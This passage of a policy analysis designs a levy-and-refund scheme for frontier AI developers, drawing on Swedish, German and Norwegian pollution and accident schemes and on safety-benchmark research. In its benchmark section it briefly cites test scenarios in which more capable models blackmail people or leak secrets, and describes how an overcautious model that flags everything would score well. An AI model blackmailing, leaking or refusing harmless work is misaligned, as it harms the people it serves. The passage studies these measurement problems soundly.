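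The auditor could also look for relabelling in neighbouring accounts. If safety spending rises by $100 million while capability spending falls by nearly as much, and the same people are working on the same projects, the developer has probably relabelled capability research as safety work. To check this, the auditor needs the capability budget, staff assignments and compute logs as well as the safety accounts.

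### The German butchers' scheme

A list of approved measures leaves less room for relabelling, because an inspector can see whether a company has carried them out. Germany's compulsory accident insurer for the meat trade, the Fleischerei-Berufsgenossenschaft, introduced such a scheme in 2002. Every year it draws up a catalogue of safety measures that go beyond the legal minimum. Companies earn points for the measures they choose to carry out that year, and the points cut their premiums by up to 5%. The number and severity of a company's accidents don't affect this discount, though the insurer separately adjusts premiums for past claims.

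*Cost-Benefit-Analysis of Economic Incentives at National Level* (Van den Broek and Krüger, 2010) evaluated the scheme for EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. About 8,000 companies, or 46%, took part. That is a lot for such a small discount, given a view also cited in the evaluation that rebates typically have to reach 25% of the premium to interest companies.

In 2007, participants had 4.6 fewer accidents per 1,000 full-time workers than non-participants, and companies that had taken part regularly had 12 fewer. Krüger calculated from the gap between the groups that the scheme had prevented 1,271 accidents in 2003 and 783 in 2007, and that the savings had exceeded the discounts from the start. The trade magazine GIT Sicherheit (2010) also reports an EU-OSHA comparison in which reportable accidents fell by 28% over six years under the scheme and by 16% in the sector as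 a whole.

It is hard to say how much of this the discount caused. Companies chose whether to join, and a well-run butcher is probably more likely both to fill in the forms and to have few accidents. The calculation of prevented accidents attributes the entire gap to the scheme, which is why the evaluation calls the savings "theoretical". Krüger also worked for the insurer. The comparison of 28% with 16% is better evidence because it uses changes instead of levels, but careful companies may also improve faster. Admitting companies in stages, in random order, would have given a much clearer answer.

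An AI levy could use the same structure. Its catalogue might give points for deleting discarded versions of a model, or for letting an outside team try to steal one. The rule about exceeding the legal minimum is worth copying, because without it the fund would pay developers to obey the law. But the insurer could see which measures weren't working because there were dozens of accidents per 1,000 workers every year. A levy authority can't wait for catastrophes to find this out, so it would have to rely on near misses and on exercises such as staged thefts. A catalogue also can't list precautions that nobody has thought of yet, and much of AI safety is still at that stage, so it suits security and routine testing better than research.

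### Paying for test scores

Paying for results lets a developer choose the best method, and a careful developer can qualify without proving that it has increased its spending. B would collect its refund even if it had been careful all along. This money isn't necessarily wasted, because if B let its standards slip, it would lose $10 million for each point its score fell. Governments already pay for results in other fields. Medicare, the American health insurer for older people, adjusts doctors' payments according to their quality scores. In AI, it is hard to find a score that rises only when a model becomes safer.

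Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. One of the tests, R-Judge, shows a model records of agents' actions and asks whether each is unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the official scale, more than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues ran. The scale gives no direct credit for recognising that a harmless record is harmless. With π as the share of unsafe records, the program's score is

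2π ÷ (1 + π)

and R-Judge's share is 52.7%. A different measure, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the same program 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. If the fund had attached money to the official score, a developer could have earned it by making its model suspicious of everything.

The choice of test also changes who gets paid. Of 18 models that took three of the tests, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It ranked last at recognising the harmless records in R-Judge, identifying only 4% of them. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests measure different behaviour, so this disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. It does mean that no single test measures safety as a whole. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each model took the tests only once.

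Tests meant to measure the same thing may not agree either. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them on safety. They grouped the safety tests under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that model rankings from tests in the same group were often only weakly correlated. Some of the tests may be bad, or "bias" may cover several different things. Either way, if a law paid for "low bias", whoever picked the test would in effect decide what the law paid for.

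An excellent safety score may also result from a safeguard outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect safety scores, but only because a filter on the developers' servers blocked every harmful request before it reached the model. The filter deserves credit as a safeguard against criminals who use the public service, but the score is no evidence of safety after a theft, because the thief would have the model without the filter. The authority has to specify whether it is paying for protection against misuse of the public service or misuse of a stolen model, and test accordingly.

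A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble the test. The authority can make this harder by keeping the questions secret, changing them every year and assigning the testers itself. Human auditors can examine things the score doesn't measure, such as how the developer handles a failed test or who can overrule the safety team, though two auditors may reach different conclusions.

### When a safety score measures capability

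Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was. For 26 chat models, they combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

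| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | About −0.5 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

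The capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so a model's ETHICS score predicted its general capability better than its score on one capability test typically predicted its score on another. Ren and colleagues call presenting such capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". Under a levy that paid for ETHICS scores, a developer could owe a fee for a larger training run and then recover some of it because the larger model scored higher.

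The models in that study are now very old, and later measurements give a more mixed picture:

- *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings from users.
- Wang and colleagues found that the answer depended on how they scored the same test. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but success on the harmless records alone had one of 0.16. In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models did worse (−0.44).
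- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares models from the same family on human rights scenarios. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points to the capability score and took 0.09 points off the harm score, on which higher is safer. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 0.61 and 0.11.

The overlap therefore has to be measured separately for each test, on current models and on enough of them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 when they tried only nine models, and it fell to 0.16 when they tested more. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

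Developers may keep using a test after researchers expose its weakness. In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised using one version of BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, to measure safety, because its scores mostly followed capability. Desai and colleagues find that accuracy on BBQ still tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests, and that it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

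When the fund pays for research on safety methods, it can partly avoid rewarding general capability by comparing the methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Across language models, the score has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so a prize for the best Brier score would go to the most accurate model. But if researchers apply two techniques to the same model, they may be able to use the score to tell which one makes the model's confidence more realistic.

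Suppose one method raises a model's safety score by ten points and its capability score by one, while another raises both by ten. The fund should prefer the first. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much safety work leaks into capabilities, which determines whether Kapelko's fund helps or harms. It can't be used for research that hasn't yet produced a method, such as theoretical work on how models represent goals, so reviewers would have to judge those projects by reading them. A finding that looks harmless today may also speed up capability research later.

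### Research that every developer can use

Funding research outside the developers is more likely to produce work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, because a university group that studies how to detect deception in models has no product to sell and few other sources of money. But a developer may stop its own work on a problem once the fund pays someone else to solve it, as the firms in Tsoy's model cut back when their supplier did more. Reviewers can pay in stages and stop when a project isn't making progress. They also need rules on conflicts of interest, since many of the people qualified to judge the work have worked for a developer or hope to.

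Outside researchers may also need access to the developers' models. If developers choose who gets it, they can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass them, so the levy's rules should require developers to give access to the projects the fund supports.

ARI's publication rule, which allows redactions for security, would turn some in-house work into shared research. It would also give auditors papers to read, although they could learn little from these about what the research cost. Some of the most useful work, such as finding ways round a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish in full, but a developer could also use redactions to hide how little it had done. The authority could ask for the full version in confidence and publish the redacted one.

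*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes leaving much of the choice of safety projects to developers through quadratic matching, which raises each project's total funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Trout, its author, suggests this would need little vetting because the government would already have set the agenda by choosing which disasters count towards developers' fees.

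The formula is extremely generous to a second contributor. If one developer has given a project $4 million and another adds $10,000, the square roots are 2,000 and 100, and the project's total becomes

(2,000 + 100)² = $4.41 million

so the $10,000 brings in $400,000 from the fund. When the second developer honestly wants the research, its contribution is useful evidence that the work would help more than one company. But developers could also trade such favours.

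Suppose several developers each have a favourite project that is of no use to the others, and each is willing to spend $4 million. They can each pay for their own project or agree to split every developer's $4 million equally among all the projects.

| Number of developers in the deal | Each gives each project | Each project receives | Top-up for each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deal) | $4 million | $4 million | None |
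| 2 | $2 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $0.8 million | $20 million | $16 million |

If five developers join the deal, the fund pays out $80 million for research that it should not have supported, and no developer spends more than it intended. Trout calls for defences against collusion, but collusion among so few companies would be hard to prove, because five developers that honestly supported the same five projects would leave the same records.

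The fund could refuse to match contributions to projects run by any developer or its affiliates. That would stop the simplest version of the deal, though developers could still trade support for each other's friendly institutes. The fund could also cap the top-up at the amount developers contribute, which would cut the loss in the five-developer case from $80 million to $20 million, but would reduce the top-up for honest, widely supported projects by just as much.

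Even without collusion, developers have little reason to back research that might show their models to be more dangerous than the assessor thinks, since such a finding would raise their fees. If the fund uses matching, it should keep part of its money for a committee that can pay for this research without the developers' support.

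## Writing the formula that makes payments equal receipts

A fixed benchmark leaves the fund short, or with money to spare, whenever the developers' scores don't happen to balance around it. The simplest remedy is to use the developers' own average score as the benchmark, so that it moves when they do. Each developer then owes

net payment = t × q × (r − r̄)

where t is the rate, q is the developer's compute, r is its risk score and r̄ is the average score of everyone in the scheme, weighted by compute. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, analyse the same formula for air pollution, and Sweden has used it since 1992 to charge power stations and factories for nitrogen oxides.

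The table applies the formula to five invented developers, with compute in units of 10^26 operations and a rate of $100 million. Scores here run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, so this rate equals the $10 million a point in the earlier examples.

| Developer | Compute | Risk score | Gross fee (t × q × r) | Refund | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 | $800 million | $620 million | Pays $180 million |
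| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | $400 million | $496 million | Receives $96 million |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | $360 million | $372 million | Receives $12 million |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | $120 million | $248 million | Receives $128 million |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | $180 million | $124 million | Pays $56 million |
| All | 30 | 0.62 on average | $1.86 billion | $1.86 billion | Zero |

The two middle columns show an equivalent way to run the scheme. The authority charges every developer for its whole score, then pays all the money back in proportion to compute, which comes to $62 million for each of the 30 units.

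The payments cancel out whatever the scores are. Added together, they come to

t × (sum of q × r − r̄ × sum of q)

and r̄ is by definition the sum of q × r divided by the sum of q, so the bracket is always zero. A simple average would not have this property. It happens to be 0.62 here as well, but if Developer 5 improved its score to 0.4, the simple average would be 0.52 and the weighted one about 0.59. A fund that used 0.52 as its benchmark would collect $200 million more than it paid out.

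Payments depend only on the differences between developers' scores, so the industry as a whole pays nothing on net. If all five developers let their scores rise (worsen) by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1 and nobody's payment changes. They could do this without any explicit agreement, which is another reason to combine the levy with a binding minimum standard.

### What a developer gains by improving

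Suppose Developer 1 improves its score from 0.8 to 0.7. With 10 units of compute, this cuts its charged risk (compute multiplied by score) by one unit and its gross fee by $100 million. But the fund now has $100 million less to pay back, and Developer 1 was due a third of that money. It loses $33 million of its refund and gains only $67 million overall. In general,

effective rate = t × (1 − the developer's share of total compute)

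which gives $67 million, $73 million, $80 million, $87 million and $93 million for the five developers in order of size.

The developer with the most compute therefore has the weakest incentive. If a precaution costs $80 million for each unit of charged risk it removes, Developer 5 would adopt it and Developer 1 would not, even if a unit of risk causes $100 million of expected harm at either company. Merging Developers 1 and 2 would weaken the incentive further, because the combined company would have 60% of the compute and an effective rate of $40 million. A sole developer would get its whole fee back, so it would have no incentive.

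Sterner and Höglund warn that refunds weaken the incentive when a few firms have large shares of output. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson, 2006), a later version of their work, finds that the incentives are essentially the same as under a tax "as long as there are many producers". A Swedish plant that produces 1% of the energy in the scheme keeps 99% of the incentive. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the designer can't ignore the correction for output share.

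The authority could raise the rate to $150 million. Developer 1 would then face the intended $100 million, but Developer 5 would face $140 million and every transfer in the table would grow by half.

The $67 million Developer 1 gains by improving comes from the other four developers. Developer 3 goes from receiving $12 million to paying $8 million without having changed anything. In a balanced scheme, every developer is better off when a rival scores badly. Each therefore has a reason to tell the assessor about a rival's hidden faults, which is useful, but also a reason to keep good safety techniques to itself. A publication rule like ARI's would limit the harm from such secrecy.

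### Keeping a developer's fee out of its own refund

The incentive weakens because Developer 1's own score is part of the average. If the authority instead compares each developer with the average of the others, Developer 1 can't change its own benchmark, so cutting a unit of charged risk saves it the full $100 million.

But this rule balances automatically only when the developers are the same size. In the example, Developer 1 is compared with an average score of 0.53 for the other four and would pay $270 million, while Developer 5 is compared with an average of 0.60 and would pay $60 million. The other three would receive $294 million in total, leaving $36 million in the fund. If Developers 1 and 4 swapped scores, the fund would be $81 million short. Leaving a developer's own score out of the average multiplies its payment or receipt by 1 ÷ (1 − its share of compute). This multiplier is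 largest for the biggest developer, so the fund gains if that developer is paying and loses if it is receiving.

Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposes a closely related rule for public goods. The government rewards people who contribute more than the average and penalises those who contribute less. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, use a version in which each person receives

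β × (own contribution − average contribution of the others)

Payments always equal receipts, because each extra dollar a person gives raises their own net receipts by the same amount that it lowers everyone else's combined. For a group of n people, β should be just under (n − 1) ÷ n. With five people that is 80%, so an extra dollar costs the giver about 20 cents. At the level of giving that is best for the group, an extra dollar produces a dollar of benefit in total. If the five are alike, the giver gets 20 cents of that benefit, which covers the cost, so they have no reason to stop short of that level.

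The rule is attractive to a regulator because it requires knowing only how many people are in the group, not what they want. That would also help a levy authority, which can't observe a developer's private gain or beliefs. However, the rule finds the best outcome for the group's members, and most of the harm in an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the group. A β of 80% would therefore still leave developers investing too little in safety.

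Bracht and colleagues tested the rule on 54 people, who played in pairs for 20 rounds without it and 20 with it. Each player divided 50 points between a private activity and one that benefited both players. The pair would do best if each player contributed 20 points. Theory predicted that each would contribute 10 without the rule, 15 with β at 1/3 and 19 with β at 9/19. Contributions rose under the rule, and the theory predicted their average level well. An earlier test by Falkinger and co-authors, *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods*, also found higher contributions. These results are encouraging evidence that people respond sensibly to a comparison with others, but the players had identical incomes and payoffs, and nobody could dispute how much anyone had contributed.

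Differences in size cause problems when the rule is applied to AI developers. For charged risk, the rule divides each developer's gross fee equally among the other four. Developer 1 would pay $535 million, while Developer 5 would receive $240 million because it is small, even though it has the worst score.

The authority could instead divide each fee among the other developers in proportion to their compute. Payments then equal receipts for any mixture of sizes, and every developer gets the full rate. Developer 5 pays again, but only $24 million, while Developer 1 pays $358 million, twice as much as under the original formula. Developer 1 would pay about $100 million even if all five developers scored 0.62, because it pays in more than it can get back. A large developer could fairly call that a tax on size. If the designer wants developers with equal scores to pay nothing, the original formula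 with a higher rate is easier to defend.

### Refunds that reward scale

Dividing the money by compute also affects how much developers train. If Developer 4 added one unit of compute and kept its score of 0.3, it would owe another $30 million under a fee with no refund. Under the balanced formula, its receipts would instead rise from $128 million to $155 million, so the scheme would pay it $27 million to train more. Even Developer 1, with a score of 0.8, would pay only $12 million for an extra unit instead of $80 million.

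In Sweden this is largely intended. Plants receive refunds in proportion to the useful energy they produce, so the charge discourages pollution without discouraging the production of heat and electricity. The effect on output was also small. Sterner and Höglund calculate that a tax without refunds at the Swedish rate would have been less than 10% of the cost of producing energy and would have cut output by 2–3%.

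Compute is a much worse basis for a refund, because it is part of what makes a run dangerous. If even a careful developer's model becomes more dangerous as it grows, the formula subsidises some of that danger. A designer who thinks that conduct matters and scale doesn't could accept this, but a compute threshold would then be hard to justify.

The rules must also define who can claim a refund. Sweden excludes nuclear power stations from its scheme because they emit no nitrogen oxides and would collect refunds for reductions they never had to make. Under an AI levy, a company that trained a very large weather-forecasting model could similarly collect refunds for risks it never had to reduce, so the rules would have to exclude it or give it a separate, smaller refund.

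Equal shares would remove the reward for scale. Each of the five developers would get $372 million and face an effective rate of $80 million, because a fifth of any saving on its fee would come out of its own refund. But a company could then set up an affiliate, train one cheap model just above the threshold and collect another share. Shares fixed by past compute avoid that, but they keep paying the developers that were largest in the past indefinitely. If the authority promises to update the shares every few years, developers have a reason to train more before each update.

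### Refunds for safety spending

The authority could also divide the fund in proportion to verified safety spending. If the five developers spend a total of $3 billion, each gets back 62 cents per dollar spent from the $1.86 billion in gross fees. If they spend $6 billion and the fees stay the same, the refund falls to 31 cents.

The next table compares this rule with the other two, using the same scores and compute and an invented split of the $3 billion.

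| Developer | Score | Safety spending | Refund by compute | Equal shares | Refund by safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | $500 million | Pays $180 million | Pays $428 million | Pays $490 million |
| 2 | 0.5 | $1 billion | Receives $96 million | Pays $28 million | Receives $220 million |
| 3 | 0.6 | $500 million | Receives $12 million | Receives $12 million | Pays $50 million |
| 4 | 0.3 | $700 million | Receives $128 million | Receives $252 million | Receives $314 million |
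| 5 | 0.9 | $300 million | Pays $56 million | Receives $192 million | Receives $6 million |

Payments equal receipts under every rule, but a refund for spending rewards safety work whether or not it succeeds. Developer 5 receives slightly more than it pays, despite having the worst score in the industry, because it spends a lot on safety for its size. That may be tolerable if the spending will lower its score next year. If the score doesn't fall, the fund is paying for safety work that isn't making the runs safer.

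Developers also can't tell in advance what their safety work will cost them, because the refund rate depends on what everyone else spends that year. A $100 million project costs its developer $38 million if the refund is 62 cents on the dollar and $69 million if it is 31 cents. A developer with a large share of the spending gets less than the quoted rate on each extra dollar. Developer 2, which does a third of the industry's safety work, gets back about 41 cents, because the extra dollar slightly lowers the refund on the billion it already spends.

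Under this formula, a developer can take money from its rivals by relabelling other spending as safety work. If Developer 2 relabels $300 million, its refund rises by $113 million and the other four developers lose that amount between them. They would then have a reason to relabel too, if only to recover their shares. If total safety spending fell to $1.5 billion, the fund would pay $1.24 for each dollar spent, and developers would profit from any expense an auditor accepted. A cap on refunds, such as 50 cents per dollar, would prevent this, and the authority could give the remaining money to outside researchers.

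A developer that pays only part of the cost will also adopt some poor precautions. At 62 cents, Developer 4 would gain about 48 cents on an extra dollar of spending, so a $100 million measure is worth adopting if it saves the developer a little over $50 million in fees. This is wasteful if the fee already equals the expected harm, but if the fee is too low, the subsidy makes up for some of the missing incentive.

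Norway has a roughly similar scheme. Businesses that join an environmental agreement are exempt from the state's tax on nitrogen oxides and instead pay into a fund that supports measures to reduce emissions. In a consultation on whether to keep the tax, the Norwegian government gives the 2026 rate as 26.94 kroner per kilogram and says the exemption is approved until the end of 2027. The threat of the tax gives businesses a reason to join the agreement, and an AI levy could use a similar threat by charging a much higher rate to developers that refuse to join.

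The consultancy Menon evaluated the exemption in *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av NOx avgift* (2024). It calculates that emissions would have been considerably higher without the agreements or some other policy, and that the largest reductions were in shipping. The fund needs no grant from the treasury, but taxpayers still bear a cost because the state gives up about 2 billion kroner a year in tax. Menon also finds that paying the full tax would have raised most companies' operating costs relatively little.

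### The Swedish charge on nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns at high temperatures, and they contribute to acid rain and damage people's lungs. In 1992, Sweden began charging operators of large boilers and other combustion units 40 kronor (then about $5) per kilogram emitted. The charge first covered about 200 plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. Sweden lowered this threshold to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996 and 25 in 1997, and raised the rate to 50 kronor in 2008.

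Measuring emissions continuously was too expensive for small plants, but taxing only large plants would have encouraged companies to run small and possibly dirtier ones. The refund solved this problem, because a large plant with average emissions lost nothing by being in the scheme. It also weakened the opposition, because many plants stood to gain.

Each January, the plants declare their emissions and energy production for the previous year. The environmental agency, Naturvårdsverket, checks the declarations, adds up the charges and works out the refund per megawatt-hour. The refund therefore adjusts to the money available. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) sets out the accounts for 2024:

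| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charges on 11,453 tonnes of emissions | 573 million kronor |
| Money left over from 2023 | 20 million kronor |
| The agency's administration | −11 million kronor |
| Held back for corrections and appeals | −20 million kronor |
| Refunded to 288 facilities | 561 million kronor |

The refund came to 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours and emitted 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour would have paid 500,000 kronor and received 861,000. A plant with the same output that emitted 0.3 kilograms per megawatt-hour would have paid 1.5 million, for a net loss of 639,000 kronor. Of the 415 combustion units, 113 gained and 302 lost. Pulp and paper mills were the largest net payers, at 43 million kronor, and power and heating plants the largest net recipients, at 35 million.

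Administration took about 2% of the charges in 2024, compared with the 0.2–0.3% that Sterner and Höglund report for the 1990s. Both shares are small, but an AI levy would probably need a larger one, because risk scores can't be measured by an instrument the way nitrogen oxides in a chimney can. The agency also sensibly requires plants to replace missing readings with calculated emissions that are deliberately high, so a plant saves money by keeping its instruments in order.

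Among the original plants, average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% between 1992 and 1998. By 2024, the average for the whole scheme was about 57% lower than at the start, but it was no lower than in 2014. The figure was 0.175 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 2014 and 0.176 in 2024, and the agency itself describes the reductions as having stagnated. Total emissions fell by only 10% between 2000 and 2024, because the plants in the scheme produced 27% more energy. A formula that rewards clean production can therefore leave total pollution almost unchanged, which is a problem if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because that requires limiting total risk.

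In a 1997 evaluation, the agency put the early reductions at 14,570 tonnes from new equipment and 4,000 tonnes from adjusting the combustion process. It estimated that legal limits alone would have achieved 5,960 tonnes, which would make the charge responsible for about two-thirds of the total. Sterner and Höglund think this understates the charge's effect, because most plants were already well below their legal limits.

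Sterner and Höglund's best evidence comes from the plants that joined in 1996 and 1997. These plants started with emission rates similar to those of the original plants in 1992, so they had apparently not improved in the intervening years. Their rates began to fall as soon as they had to pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency also found that a Swedish coal-fired plant emitted about half as much as plants with similar technology in other countries, but this is only one plant. Sterner and Höglund acknowledge that they can't fully evaluate the scheme, because few plants outside it measured their emissions reliably. A later study, *Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (2014), links investment more directly to the financial incentive. It found that the more a plant could save on its net charge, the more likely it was to install equipment that cleans the gases after combustion,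 but it found no such effect for other technologies.

Sweden's paper industry once proposed a separate scheme for each industry, which would have ended its payments to the power companies. Sweden had hundreds of plants, so it could have done this without losing much of the incentive, but separate pools would severely weaken the incentive among only five AI developers. If Developers 1 and 2 formed their own pool, their effective rates would fall to $44 million and $56 million.

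More recently, Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift* has proposed returning only 60% of the money. It argues that the full refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions and subsidises energy from combustion. The second criticism is stronger. For a plant with 1% of the output, abolishing the refund altogether would raise the gain from cutting a kilogram of NOx only from 49.50 to 50 kronor. The refund mainly makes it cheaper to burn more fuel.

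For a large AI developer, both criticisms apply. If the levy fund returned 60% of the gross fees in proportion to compute, Developer 1's effective rate would rise from $67 million to $80 million, and training more would earn a smaller refund. The remaining $744 million could pay for research done outside the developers, and the scheme would still be self-financing. Developer 1 would pay $428 million, and only Developer 4 would still receive money, about $29 million. An industry-wide decline in standards would also no longer be free, since a rise of 0.1 in every score would cost the five developers $120 million in total.

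## Keeping the fund in balance as developers enter, leave and change

The balanced formula uses the average of the developers' actual scores, so no developer knows its final bill until everyone else's score is in. A company planning a billion-dollar run would prefer to know the benchmark before it starts. If the authority fixes the benchmark in advance, however, the fund bears the uncertainty instead, which is how some car feebates have ended up in deficit. The fund's balance for the year is then

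t × Q × (r̄ − b)

where Q is the developers' total compute, b is the benchmark, and t and r̄ are again the rate and the weighted average score.

The five invented developers from the balanced formula have 30 units of compute between them and an average score of 0.62. If the authority keeps the rate at $100 million and the benchmark at 0.62, and the average score then falls to 0.50, the fund will be $360 million short. The table shows one way this could happen.

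| Developer | Compute | Old score | New score | Benchmark fixed at 0.62 | Benchmark reset to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Receives $20 million | Pays $100 million |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Receives $176 million | Receives $80 million |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Receives $72 million | Zero |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Receives $128 million | Receives $80 million |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Pays $36 million | Pays $60 million |
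| All | 30 | 0.62 | 0.50 | $360 million short | Zero |

The fund runs short because the developers responded to the scheme as intended. Four of the five are now below the benchmark and can claim money, and only Developer 5 still pays. Growth in compute makes the shortfall larger. If all five had also tripled their compute, the same scores would have left the fund $1.08 billion short.

Entry and exit have similar effects. With the old scores, the fund would lose $180 million in net payments if Developer 1 left and save $128 million if Developer 4 left. A careful newcomer with three units of compute and a score of 0.3 would cost the fund $96 million.

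A benchmark that follows the average prevents the deficit, but one developer's exit changes what the others pay or receive, just as one developer's improvement does. If Developer 1 left, the average would drop from 0.62 to 0.53, and Developer 3 would go from receiving $12 million to paying $42 million.

### How many developers keep taking risks

A simpler case shows how the fee, the refund and the number of risky runs depend on one another. All developers have runs of the same size, and each takes either the high-risk course or the safe one. If a share x of them takes the high-risk course and pays a fee f, and the safe developers divide the money equally, each safe developer receives

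f × x ÷ (1 − x)

The high-risk course brings a private gain of g, of which g − f is left after the fee. If that is more than the refund, safe developers have a reason to switch to the high-risk course, and if it is less, high-risk developers have a reason to become safe. The share therefore settles where the two are equal:

g − f = f × x ÷ (1 − x), which gives x = 1 − f ÷ g

This holds as long as the fee f is below the private gain g. With ten developers, a private gain of $500 million and a fee of $300 million, 40% of developers pay the fee. These four pay a total of $1.2 billion, and the other six receive $200 million each. The four also keep $200 million each of their private gain after the fee, so neither group does better.

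If only two developers took the high-risk course, the eight safe ones would receive $75 million each, and some would be tempted to switch. If six took it, the four safe ones would receive $450 million each, and some of the six would want to become safe.

The refund therefore provides much of the deterrence here. Without it, a $300 million fee would deter nobody, because each developer would still be $200 million better off taking the high-risk course. All ten would take it, and the fund would collect $3 billion. In this model, a designer who wants to spend the money on outside research has to set the fee above the private gain to deter anyone. A lower fee can deter some developers if the fund refunds the money to safe ones.

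If safe developers must spend the refund on extra safety work, and so value each dollar of it at 50 cents, the share of high-risk developers settles at 57% instead of 40%.

The calculation assumes that developers move towards whichever course pays better, as players copy successful rivals in *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race. But frontier developers make only one or two such decisions a year, and they may all react to the same news. If eight developers took the high-risk course, the two safe ones would receive $1.2 billion each. All eight might then switch to the safe course the next year, leaving nobody to pay for the refunds, and in the third year they might all switch back. The authority could reduce these swings by publishing provisional scores during the year, so that developers could see the expected refund shrinking before they committed.

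With only ten developers, the number taking risks could also settle at five. The five safe developers would then receive $300 million each, while each high-risk developer would have $200 million left. A high-risk developer would gain nothing by switching, because the fund would lose its fee and have to pay six refunds instead of five, reducing each refund to $200 million.

### What happens when a developer enters or leaves

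Suppose a seventh safe developer joins a fund with four high-risk developers and six safe ones. The seven safe developers now share the $1.2 billion, and each receives about $171 million. If a high-risk developer leaves instead, the fund has $900 million, and the six safe developers receive $150 million each.

In both cases, a safe developer now receives less than the $200 million it could keep by taking the high-risk course. After the entry, one safe developer has a reason to switch, which would bring the number of payers to five and the refund to $250 million. After the exit, one has a reason to switch and replace the developer that left, which would raise the refund to $240 million. The entry of a safe developer can therefore lead another to take the high-risk course, and the exit of a high-risk developer may not reduce the number of high-risk runs.

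The authority could prevent the switch by raising the fee to about $318 million after the entry or $333 million after the exit. These figures assume that the private gain stays at $500 million, but an entrant might change that gain, for instance by making it more valuable to release a model first.

### Why the revenue disappears as the runs become safe

The next table shows where the same ten developers settle at different fees.

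| Fee | High-risk developers | Total collected | Refund to each safe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8 | $800 million | $400 million |
| $250 million | 5 | $1.25 billion | $250 million |
| $300 million | 4 | $1.2 billion | $200 million |
| $400 million | 2 | $800 million | $100 million |
| $450 million | 1 | $450 million | $50 million |
| $500 million | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

The fund collects the most when the fee is half the private gain and half the developers take the high-risk course. Raising the fee further makes the industry safer but reduces the fund's revenue, which falls to zero once no developer takes the high-risk course.

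That is a good outcome if the money was only meant to persuade developers to become safe, but it is bad for a research group with a five-year grant from the fund, because new models will keep bringing new problems to study even if every developer is careful.

Lasting safety work therefore needs another source of money, such as a flat charge on a broad base. An annual charge of $40 million on each of the ten developers would pay for a $400 million research programme each year. The authority could then set the risk fee slightly above $500 million and treat any revenue from it as a bonus. It could also invest some of the early revenue, but this would replace only a small part of the income. A year's receipts of $1.2 billion, invested at 4%, would yield $48 million a year.

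### Ways to repair a shortfall

The authority can respond to a shortfall by changing the subsidies, the levies or the timing of either, and each choice makes a different party bear the uncertainty.

| Repair | Who bears the uncertainty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divide only what the fund collected | Developers due a refund | Refunds can shrink to almost nothing |
| Reset the benchmark every year | The fund for a year, then all developers | The benchmark is always a year behind |
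| Recalculate the fee | Developers that pay | A few payers may face enormous bills |
| Hold a reserve | Developers that paid into it earlier | It runs out if the shortfall continues |
| Phase in entrants | New developers | It protects established companies from competition |

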